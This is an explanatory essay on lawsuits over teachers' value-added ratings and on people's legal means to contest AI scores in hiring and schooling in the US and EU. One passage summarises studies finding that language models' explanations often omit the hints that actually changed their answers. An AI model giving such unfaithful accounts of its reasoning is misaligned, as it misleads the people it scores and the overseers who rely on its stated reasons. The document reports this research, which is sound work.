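Most teachers who sued over value-added ratings argued either that the scores were too poor a measure to use or that teachers had no fair way to contest a score that could get them fired. Federal courts in Florida, Tennessee and Texas rejected the argument about quality, but the Texas court sided with Houston's teachers on the right to contest a score. Courts in New York and New Mexico applied stricter tests from state law, and teachers did better there.

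Of the 15 known lawsuits, four were in New Mexico, three each in New York and Tennessee, two in Florida, and one each in Louisiana, Nevada and Texas (Geiger, Amrein-Beardsley and Holloway, 2020, *Using test scores to evaluate and hold school teachers accountable*). Amrein-Beardsley gave expert evidence for the teachers in several of these cases, so her accounts are not neutral.

### Ratings from subjects the teachers did not teach

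The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts also read it to bar policies with no rational purpose, under a doctrine called substantive due process. Unless a policy discriminates against a protected group or burdens a fundamental right, a federal court applies rational-basis review, which upholds the policy if someone could reasonably think it serves a legitimate aim. The state need not produce evidence, and the people suing must rule out every conceivable justification.

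Florida's teachers tested this standard by challenging a policy that looked hard to defend. A 2011 law made test-score growth at least half of each teacher's evaluation, but the state's model worked only for English teachers in grades 4 to 10 and mathematics teachers in grades 4 to 8. Most districts had no other tests, so they rated an art teacher, for example, on how her students did in English and mathematics. If a teacher's students had no usable scores, the district used a figure for the whole school.

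Seven of these teachers and three local unions sued, but the federal appeals court that covers Florida ruled against them in July 2015 in *Cook v. Bennett* (reproduced by FindLaw). The teachers had conceded that officials could reasonably believe that a teacher can improve results across a school and that the model can detect the improvement, and the court found this concession sufficient. It wrote that the model "may even be a poor one" for improving instruction, but that it was still rational to expect the model to help. The court acknowledged "some unfair results" and left it to voters to correct them.

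The court's examples of measures that would fail included a Mississippi school district's rule that teachers must reach a minimum score on the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for postgraduate study. An earlier court had struck down the rule because nobody disputed that the test could not predict good teaching. A measure therefore fails only if it lacks even a weak connection to its purpose.

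A month earlier, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee had reached the same result in *Wagner v. Haslam*. One of the teachers who sued, Jennifer Braeuner, taught art at a middle school. In 2013–14 the school's overall value-added rating fell from 5 to 1, and her overall rating fell from 5 to 3, although observers still rated her highly. Her lower rating made her ineligible for tenure at that point. The teachers gave the example of an art teacher who teaches 200 of a school's 1,000 students. Four-fifths of the students used to calculate her score would be students she did not teach, and none of the tests would cover art.

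The judge, Aleta Trauger, expected non-lawyers to read the opinion, so she explained what "rational" means in constitutional law. A policy can be rational in this sense without being sensible, effective or supported by evidence, and even if there is proof that it does not work. Trauger listed possible justifications for the school-wide scores. Students of a good physical education teacher might be healthier and pay more attention in other lessons, and companies often base bonuses on the whole firm's profits. Her example of an irrational measure was rating Tennessee's teachers by whether the local baseball team had a winning season.

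Neither case decided whether individual value-added scores were accurate, because the teachers did not challenge them. But if the Constitution allows a state to rate an art teacher on mathematics results that other teachers produced, a mathematics teacher has little chance of showing that using her own students' results is irrational.

### The argument from 68 percent confidence

Two teachers in Knox County, Tennessee, challenged their individual scores after losing bonuses of $1,500 to $2,000. The district had told one of them, Lisa Trout, that her rating would depend on results for the whole school system, which would have earned her a bonus. It instead used the results of her own algebra students, which a counsellor had entered without her knowledge, and gave her the lowest score. By the time she found out, the deadline for a complaint had passed.

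Mark Taylor, a science teacher, got the lowest score based on the results of 22 of his 142 students. The rest took an advanced course that the state test did not cover, and they averaged 91 percent on a local exam. Taylor's parents knew William Sanders, who had created Tennessee's system. Sanders replied "of course not" when asked whether a score from so few students was a proper basis for judging a teacher overall.

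In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), Judge Harry Mattice dismissed two teachers' federal claims before trial, mainly because the Constitution does not protect a bonus in the way it can protect a job. A teacher who is owed a bonus can sue for breach of contract in state court, and he left the two free to do so. But he added that their case would have failed even if the Constitution did protect bonuses, because the scores passed rational-basis review.

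The teachers' main statistical objection was that Tennessee gave below-average ratings on weak evidence. It put a teacher at level 2 of 5 if her result was at least one standard error below expected growth, which the parties described as 68 percent confidence that her students had grown less than average. Researchers usually require 95 percent. Mattice replied that civil courts decide cases on the balance of probabilities, which he put at 51 percent, and he concluded that 68 percent must be enough for a state.

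The statistics behind this comparison are slightly wrong. On a normal curve, 68 percent of results fall within one standard error on either side of the middle, and about 16 percent fall more than one standard error below it. A teacher whose true effect is exactly average therefore has a 16 percent chance of scoring −1 or lower. The probability that a teacher who scores −1 is really below average also depends on how much teachers differ, so neither figure gives it. If the scores have a reliability of 0.4 and both the errors and the true effects follow normal curves, that probability is about 74 percent.

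Mattice was therefore right that such a teacher is more likely than not to be below average. But this establishes very little, because about half of all teachers are below average, many of them only slightly. A civil court that was 74 percent sure that a teacher was below average would still have to decide whether that justified a penalty, a decision that rational-basis review does not require.

The teachers also argued that nobody had validated the state's tests for judging teachers. This was a serious objection under the professional testing standards, which require evidence for each use of a test. Mattice called it a red herring, because the teachers had not disputed the state's claim that the statistical model itself was valid. He wrote that their criticisms of the method were "not unfounded", but that the Constitution requires a rational basis for a law, "not a statistically significant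 basis".

### Houston's policy of dismissing teachers on their scores

In 2012 the Houston school district added a new ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data". Its goal was to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers whom the scores classed as ineffective. It never came close, but the share who left rose from 20.3 percent to 25 percent over three years.

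The district said it had not dismissed anyone on value-added scores alone, but the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that the record "indicates otherwise". The union's president had identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or changed jobs before any formal hearing. The district had also approved severance deals for dozens of other teachers after proposing to end their contracts, partly because of their students' lack of progress.

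The union and nine teachers sued in 2014 for an order to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts. Because they sought an order rather than compensation, they had to show only a realistic threat to their jobs. Most of the teachers had a legally protected interest in those jobs, because a permanent contract could be ended only for good cause and a fixed-term contract gave the teacher a right to finish the term. In the Knox County case, by contrast, the teachers had lost only bonuses.

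Procedural due process requires a fair procedure before the state takes away a protected interest. The federal appeals court that covers Texas had long required, among other things, that a teacher's employer explain its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Texas law also gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing, a representative and the right to question witnesses. These rights did little to help a teacher challenge a value-added score, because nobody at the hearing could check it.

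The district gave teachers some information, including a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to each teacher, and the share of each student's instruction credited to that teacher. But SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which was paying $680,000 a year for the service, according to Close and Amrein-Beardsley in Phi Delta Kappan. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. Rothstein, the teachers' expert, could not reproduce them either, although he had much more access to the computer code.

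### The air traffic controllers' drug tests

The teachers relied mainly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers. The government dismissed them after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The test results were the only evidence of drug use in the record, and the laboratory's samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted to test them independently. The controllers could question the laboratory's director about its methods at their hearing, but the appeals court still overturned the dismissals, because knowing how a laboratory generally works does not show whether it mixed up two samples on a particular day.

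The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas agreed that the same principle covered the teachers. It thought their case was stronger in one way, because urine tests for drugs are routine and widely accepted, while the school district admitted that experts disagreed about value-added models.

The district argued that it should not have to let teachers check their scores, because the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court replied that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district then had to give up the policy. The district also said that nobody has a right to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point", but in Houston an error of 0.01 could change a rating.

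Finally, the district said a hearing officer was free to ignore the score. The court found this impossible to believe because the school board had made low scores an official ground for ending contracts and set a target for removing teachers who got them.

The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on all the teachers' claims. In May 2017 the court decided them as follows:

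| Claim | Teachers' argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | They could not check or contest their scores | Could go to trial |
| Substantive due process | The scores had no rational link to good teaching | Failed, because a crude measure is enough |
| Vagueness | They could not tell how to earn a better score | Failed, because they knew that low scores could cost them their jobs |
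| Equal protection | Supervisors had to match their own ratings to the scores | Failed, because this was not a way of classifying teachers, and the scores passed rational-basis review anyway |

Rothstein's testimony helped the district on the second claim. He admitted under oath that there was "pretty good evidence" that the scores correlated with teachers' real effects on test results. His testimony fits the evidence from random assignment and was more than the district needed under rational-basis review.

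Formally, the Houston court only refused to dismiss the teachers' claim, and the dispute ended before a trial. *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020) states that the court found a violation of the teachers' rights. The opinion does use strong language, calling the teachers "unfairly subject to mistaken deprivation" of their jobs.

The district settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national union, the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test, to set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district had not hired a replacement since dropping SAS's system in 2016.

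### A correct score and a valid score

In a footnote, the Houston court distinguished whether a score is accurate from whether it measures good teaching, two questions that the public argument often mixed up. Only accuracy mattered to the procedural claim. The court considered a score accurate if the vendor followed its own method, used the right data and ran properly tested software.

Ms Reyes's 25 students averaged 0.31 below their predictions, which put her 2.07 standard errors below expected growth and in Houston's lowest band. If a clerk had mistakenly listed a student from another class as hers, and that student fell 1.5 below the prediction, removing the student would reduce the average shortfall to 0.26, or 1.70 standard errors, and move her up a band. Anyone with the right records could prove that the original score was inaccurate.

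The corrected score could still be invalid, for example if the test left out much of what she taught. No audit of the software would reveal that, because the software would have worked as SAS designed it.

In Houston, Ms Reyes could have seen the extra name on her list, but she could not have worked out how much it had lowered her score or found a mistake in a colleague's data that affected hers. Publishing the formula would not have been enough.

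The ruling therefore protected teachers from errors in calculating their scores, but not from the use of a poor measure. If Houston had opened its code and data to inspection and corrected every mistake, the procedural claim would have been much weaker, and the district could have kept dismissing teachers based on scores that many researchers thought unfit for that purpose.

### An error found months later in Washington

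The kind of mistake that worried the Houston court had already happened in Washington, DC. In December 2013 the city's school system disclosed that 44 teachers had received wrong ratings for the previous school year because of a calculation error. The research firm Mathematica had calculated the scores. Some ratings were too high and others too low, and the district had dismissed one teacher because of a low rating.

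The error occurred even though the school system had used value-added scores since 2009 and Mathematica was an experienced contractor. It was small compared with the uncertainty in any year's scores. But it was found only after the ratings had taken effect, and a teacher with a low score had no obvious way to tell whether the cause was a programming mistake or a bad year. One reason to let outsiders reproduce scores is that they may find such errors before anyone loses a job.

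A teacher's score can change late even when nobody made a mistake. Tennessee recalculated its scores each year from the latest five years of test results. The Knox County teachers alleged that this could change an earlier score after a district had already acted on it. An appeal procedure would then need a rule on which version counts.

### Sheri Lederman's fall from 14 points to 1

New York law gave teachers a better way to challenge a score. Anyone harmed by a state agency's decision can ask a court to cancel it as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it has no sound basis in reason or disregards the facts. The person who complains still has the burden of proof, but the court examines the agency's actual decision and reasons, whereas a federal court on rational-basis review accepts any reason someone could imagine.

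Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade on Long Island. In 2012–13 the state gave her 14 of 20 points for her students' growth, which counted as "effective", but the next year it gave her 1 point, or "ineffective". In both years her students reached the state's standards at about twice the average rate. She had not lost pay or faced discipline, but she sued to have the score removed.

The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Of her students' 32 test results, 26 were below those of similar students elsewhere. The distinction is fair in principle, but a student who starts with a very high score has almost no room to improve. One of her students had scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, at the top of the state, and the model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The student got 64 questions right and two wrong, and received a score of 377 and a growth rating of 27 out of 100.

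Justice Roger McDonough, in *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), cancelled the rating. He gave five reasons:

- There was convincing evidence of bias against teachers with very strong or very weak students.
- Her class was small and had many high-performing students.
- Such students could not show as much growth as others.
- The state had not explained the fall from 14 to 1.
- The state fixed in advance how many teachers would get each rating.

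He found the last reason the most telling. The state put 7 percent of teachers in the lowest category and 9 percent in the next lowest, regardless of whether students statewide had done better or worse than the year before.

The evidence of bias was less one-sided than the ruling suggests. The state's expert had compared Lederman with the 100 teachers whose students had the most similar earlier scores. Among those teachers, 3 percent were rated ineffective and 12 percent were in the next category up, compared with 7 and 9 percent of teachers statewide, so teachers of strong students were not rated noticeably worse as a group. McDonough said the comparison was not detailed enough for him to assess.

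The unexplained fall is stronger evidence against the score. In 2014–15 Lederman's rating returned to "effective", with a score much closer to 14 than to 1. A noisy measure of a small class can produce a fall and recovery of this size. This pattern does not prove that her teaching was equally good in all three years, but the state never offered another explanation.

The ruling cancelled only one of Lederman's scores. She had also asked the court to ban the state's method, but by then the state's education board had suspended its use in employment decisions until 2019 and created a way to appeal. McDonough held that a ruling on the method would no longer have any practical effect and declined to make one.

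### New Mexico's three-year injunction

New Mexico's law required teacher evaluations to be objective and uniform. The teachers' unions could much more easily argue that the ratings violated this requirement than that they were irrational. In December 2015 Judge David Thomson issued a preliminary injunction that barred the state from rewarding or punishing teachers for their results until a trial. The state could keep collecting data and improving the system.

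Thomson called the system "a Beta test where the teachers bear the burden", according to *New Mexico Court Halts Schools' Use of Teacher Evaluation System* (Sawchuk, 2015). He also wrote that it was more like a "cafeteria-style" system than a model, with a mix of measures that varied alarmingly between districts. Growth in test scores could make up half of a teacher's rating. The state said it had not used the ratings to penalise anyone, but Geiger and colleagues reported that it had marked the files of low-rated teachers, which kept some of them from moving to other jobs in the state.

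*The Beginning of the End of VAM* (2015), a post on Ravitch's blog by John Thompson, a teacher and historian, describes some of the evidence. The state rated one teacher with 160 students on the scores of only 73. One district used 63 different tests. Albuquerque, the largest district, sent the state 1,728 queries about its data. Elementary teachers there whose ratings depended most on value-added scores were five times as likely to fall below "effective" as colleagues whose ratings depended on them less. Thompson opposed the ratings, and these figures come from his summary of the order, but they bear directly on whether the system was uniform.

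Thomas Kane, the economist who defends value-added scores, also testified. According to Thompson, Kane said he could estimate the system's average error rate but not the error for any individual teacher. Research on forecast bias has the same limit, which matters more in court because a case may be about one person.

Thomson found that New Mexico's practice did not resemble the theory behind value-added models, though he did not reject the models in general. Given that mismatch, earlier federal rulings did not help the state much, because those courts had asked only whether a policy could conceivably work.

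NM Political Report's *APS halts teacher punishments tied to test scores* estimated that the injunction suspended consequences for more than 1,500 teachers in Albuquerque alone. The court planned a trial for April 2016 but postponed it repeatedly. When it put off an October 2017 date, the unions blamed the state for failing to hand over data, according to KRWG's *New Mexico Teacher Evaluation Lawsuit Delayed Again* (2017). The trial never took place. In January 2019 a new governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, ordered test results removed from teacher evaluations, Education Week reported. By then the temporary order had kept the consequences on hold for just over three years.

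Geiger and colleagues later analysed the state's data. Between the first two years, 32 percent of teachers stayed in the same fifth of value-added scores and 28 percent moved by two fifths or more. Random scores would have produced figures of 20 and 48 percent. Classroom observations were somewhat steadier, with 39 percent of teachers staying in the same fifth and 21 percent moving by two or more. The value-added scores therefore contained some information, but the state never had to show in court that it was enough to justify the consequences.

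### What the lawsuits changed

Houston's teachers gained protection from being fired over scores they could not check, and Lederman's rating was cancelled. New Mexico's teachers faced no consequences from their ratings before a new governor changed the policy. In another Texas case, the state's education commissioner agreed to remove specific measures of student performance from the teacher appraisal rules. As a result, the state no longer required districts to use test scores or value-added ratings, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Texas AFT reaches settlement with TEA commissioner on teacher evaluation requirements*.

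Politicians changed the rating systems more than judges did, sometimes while a case was still under way. Florida amended its law before the appeals court ruled, to let districts choose how to measure students' performance in subjects without a state test. Tennessee won in court, but its legislature had already voted to reduce the weight of value-added scores temporarily while the state introduced a new test, as Chalkbeat's *Federal judge dismisses TEA lawsuit challenging TVAAS in teacher bonuses* (2016) reported. The lawsuits probably added to the political pressure, but so did parents' opposition to testing and the end of federal incentives, and nobody has separated these effects.

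The rulings did not end the use of the scores elsewhere. The Houston opinion came from a trial court, so other courts could find it persuasive but did not have to follow it. In the survey of state education departments by Close and colleagues, 12 states still allowed or encouraged districts to dismiss teachers based solely or mainly on value-added data. Another 23 allowed or encouraged dismissals based on the data combined with other evidence.

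None of these six cases reached a trial on whether value-added scores validly measure teaching. The federal courts did not need to decide that question, New York's court ruled on only one score, and the disputes in Houston and New Mexico ended early. The courts also did not decide how much access a teacher needs in order to check a score. The Houston court might be satisfied if a district let an independent expert rerun the whole calculation in confidence, without giving teachers their colleagues' data, or it might require the district to give each teacher the means to rerun it herself.

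## Giving reasons and appeals when AI scores people

Houston's teachers knew their scores and could see which students the scores were based on. A job applicant rejected by an AI grader may not know that one was used. To contest a wrong score, a person has to find out that it exists, get reasons for it, see the evidence behind it, have someone recalculate it or assess the work afresh, and get a remedy in time to help. American law covers some of these steps for some people. European law covers more, but its main rules on AI in schools and hiring do not apply until December 2027.

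Suppose Ms Reyes leaves her district and applies to a private school. The school's software gives her application 62 out of 100, and the principal reads only applications that score 65 or more.

### Why the US Constitution rarely protects applicants

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what states do, and courts treat a public school district as part of the state. Private schools are not part of the state, so the amendment does not require one to give Ms Reyes notice, reasons or a hearing, though another law might.

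Applying to a public school would not help her much. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a public university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no right to a hearing, because due process protects a job someone already has a claim to, not one they hope to get. Houston's standard, that teachers must be able to check scores that could get them fired, is therefore most relevant when a public body uses an AI grader to dismiss staff.

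Students at public schools may have a better claim than applicants. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court ruled that Florida could not deny diplomas to students for failing a test on material that schools had not taught. But in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court had held that a public university can dismiss a student for poor academic work without a formal hearing, because such decisions rest on expert judgement that courts are badly placed to review. If an AI grader's mark kept a student from graduating, the student could argue that no expert had judged the work, and the state could reply that experts had designed and checked the grader.

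For most applicants, the useful laws are those on discrimination and credit reporting, and state and city rules on automated hiring.

### Finding out that a score exists

In the largest American lawsuit over AI hiring, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its system had rejected him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, and a claim that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider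 only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. Each member must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence this happened to most of them. According to Workday's filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), 112 of the employers the applicants applied to had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, but applicants reported the same rejection or silence from both kinds of employer.

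Workday uses this as evidence that its software did not cause the rejections, but the evidence is weak because most applications fail whoever reads them. To learn more, the court would need rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off. Only about 18 percent of these employers used a disputed feature, so even applicants who knew that an employer used Workday could not tell whether a grader had scored them. Workday also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it.

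Claims Journal reports that there have been few such suits, and that experts think this is partly because applicants often do not know when employers use AI. Some states now require notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that will require larger businesses, from 1 January 2027, to give notice before they let automated technology replace human judgement in hiring. Applicants will also be able to ask how the technology reached its result.

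Other state rules help after an applicant has found out. California's hiring regulations, in force since October 2025, may make vendors legally responsible as employers' agents (Holland & Hart, *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*). Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with rights to correct wrong data and appeal to a person, but its legislature postponed it before it took effect. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado among the places with significant developments in the first half of 2026, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to the state's law.

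Epstein Becker Green also reports that the most comprehensive draft AI bill in Congress would leave states free to regulate AI in employment. Federal enforcement has become less certain. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing the rule against "disparate impact" contradicts the main employment discrimination law. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without a good business reason. Many complaints about AI graders are likely to be of this kind. Applicants can still sue, because a memo cannot repeal the law.

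### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the best-known American law on AI hiring tools, Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that relies on such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit compares how often a tool favours different groups. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median and divides it by the share in the group with the highest share. If 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women score above the median, the shares are 60 and 40 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.67. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

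A program that scored everyone at random would get a ratio near 1 in a large enough sample, so such a ratio would not show that the tool chooses good employees. A ratio of 0.67 would not prove bias either, because the two groups' applications might differ. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case. They also give Ms Reyes no information about her own score of 62.

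Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover them, because it applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or outweighs everything else in the decision. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. When these documents are missing, people outside the company can't easily tell whether it broke the law, doesn't use such a tool, or decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

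Mills puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely looked for violations. The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the responsible city department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. A system that relies on complaints works badly if applicants don't know that software scored them and many complaints don't reach the department.

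### Treating a score as a credit report

Another lawsuit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that collect information about people and sell reports on them, including background checks for employers. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold, which sells AI hiring software. They allege that its 0-to-5 scores for applicants' "likelihood of success" are consumer reports under this law, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The software also allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads the application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold also used information that was not in the application and gave applicants no meaningful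 chance to dispute the result.

If the applicants are right, the law would give people like Ms Reyes several of the steps they now lack. The employer would have to tell her about the report in a separate document and get her written permission, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. The employer would also have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of the report. It would then have to wait a reasonable time before making the rejection final and send her a second notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). If she disputed something in the report, the vendor would normally have 30 days to investigate and correct or delete anything wrong.

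The case was still pending in the autumn of 2026. The federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance in October 2024 that supported the applicants' view of such scores, but withdrew it in May 2025. Even a win for the applicants would leave gaps. The law covers reports from outside companies, so an employer that ran its own AI grader would probably not be covered. The right to dispute a report also mainly allows people to correct facts. Ms Reyes could insist on a correction if the report gave her two years of teaching experience instead of twelve, but she would have more trouble disputing how heavily the grader weighed those years. The Houston ruling had a similar limit.

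### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds private companies as well as public bodies. It bars decisions that significantly affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

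In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The case concerned a woman who had been refused a loan and SCHUFA, the German credit agency that scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied the score and someone else made the decision, an argument other vendors might make.

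The Court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank counted as making the decision. The woman could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Houston's teachers had likewise been unable to get an explanation of their scores from either the school district or the company that calculated them.

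The ruling concerned credit, but the GDPR's preamble also gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If Ms Reyes applied to a European school that rejected everyone who scored below 65 without reading their applications, the vendor's score would very probably count as a decision. A school could avoid this by having someone seriously consider each application. Merely having someone approve the software's choices might not be enough, and the experiments in which recruiters followed AI advice suggest that reviewers can easily end up doing only that. How often the reviewer departs from the score would be useful evidence of whether the review is serious.

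### Explanations and trade secrets

The Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessor. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, explains that the assessor must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to show how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

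A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The Houston court had left SAS's trade secrets protected and faulted the district's policy.

An explanation that a customer can understand may be too general for an expert to check the result. Someone contesting a score may therefore need both a plain explanation and enough technical detail for an expert or regulator to test it.

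Students in Europe can also use the GDPR to see how their work was marked. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so the candidate has a right to access them. The same reasoning should cover an AI grader's comments. The ruling doesn't give candidates a right to correct wrong answers.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for uses it classes as high-risk, including deciding admissions, marking students' work, filtering job applications and evaluating employees. Providers of these systems must document them, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The schools and employers that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, tell the people affected that the system is being used and keep the logs for at least six months. Someone significantly affected by a decision can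 ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties were set to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk rules for education and employment to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to be much use before then, and people in Europe must rely mainly on the GDPR and on discrimination and employment law in the meantime.

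### Whether the stated reason produced the score

An AI grader can easily write a reason for every score, but that reason may not be what produced the score. Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They nudged two models towards wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, for example by suggesting an answer in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers read mentioned the nudge.

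Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced them. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When the hint led a model to change its answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither had them mark essays or applications. But an AI grader also has to choose a verdict and justify it, so an applicant has no good reason to assume that its explanation is complete.

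The Court's idea of showing how different data would have changed the result offers a better check, because anyone with access to the grader can try it. Suppose the school tells Ms Reyes that she scored 62 because she has little experience with children who are learning English. She also has a two-year gap in employment, which the explanation does not mention. An expert runs three versions of her application ten times each, with these invented results:

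| Version of the application | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.8 |
| Two years of teaching English learners added | 64.1 |
| Employment gap removed | 68.0 |

If single scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9. Adding experience raised the average score by only 0.3, which could easily be chance. Removing the gap raised it by 4.2, more than four standard errors, and took the application past the cut-off. The stated reason was therefore misleading, and the gap might support a disability claim like the one in the Workday case if she had been ill during it.

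One run of each version would not have been enough, because the standard error would have been 2.8 and a difference of 4.2 could have been chance.

### What a rerun can verify

None of this is possible unless the employer or vendor has kept the right records. To reproduce an AI grader's score, someone needs at least the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | An upgrade can shift marks even if the model's name barely changes |
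| Full instructions and rubric | A small change in wording can change verdicts |
| Settings, including temperature and number of runs | They affect how much scores vary |
| The input as the model received it | Software may lose a page or scramble a table when it converts a file |
| The model's full output and the rules for turning it into a score | A program may misread the output or treat a missing verdict as a fail |
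| The other applications, if the grader ranked them | A rank depends on who else applied |
| Any change by a person | It shows who made the final decision |

Most laws require less than this. California's hiring regulations require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, but old data are of limited use if the provider has withdrawn the model. An employer can avoid that problem by using an openly available model and keeping a copy. Disputes can last much longer than the six months for which the AI Act requires logs to be kept. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court ruled in December 2023.

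Even with complete records, rerunning an AI grader may give the same application a different score, so no single run is the correct one. Houston's value-added calculation, by contrast, had one correct result for a given set of data and code. If Ms Reyes's scores follow a normal curve around 63.8 with a standard deviation of 2, a single run will reach 65 about 27 percent of the time, so her rejection was partly due to chance. The school could reduce the effect of chance by averaging several runs for every applicant before making any decision.

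A rerun is a good way to catch clerical mistakes. If the software had scored someone else's file under Ms Reyes's name, running the right file would probably reveal it. But a grader that marks people down for employment gaps will do so on every run. Someone has to edit the application, as the expert did, to find that kind of error. To judge whether Ms Reyes deserved an interview, a person who knows the job has to read her application, preferably without seeing the score.

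### The teacher who noticed a zero

An error in Massachusetts shows how a scoring failure can come to light. The state uses an automated engine to mark essays in its annual MCAS tests. The engine was trained on thousands of essays that people had marked, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grades 3 to 8, the engine gives the first mark, and people also mark 10 percent of the essays as a check. In grade 10, a person also marks every essay.

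In the summer of 2025 the state gave school districts preliminary results and time to report problems. In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some marks did not fit the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, marked three of them again. One was off by one point and another by two. The third had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, traced the problem to a temporary technical fault. Cognia had the affected essays marked again by early August, before the autumn, when families normally get full reports.

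The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts, an average of nearly ten essays per district. The state described the average as one or two students per district.

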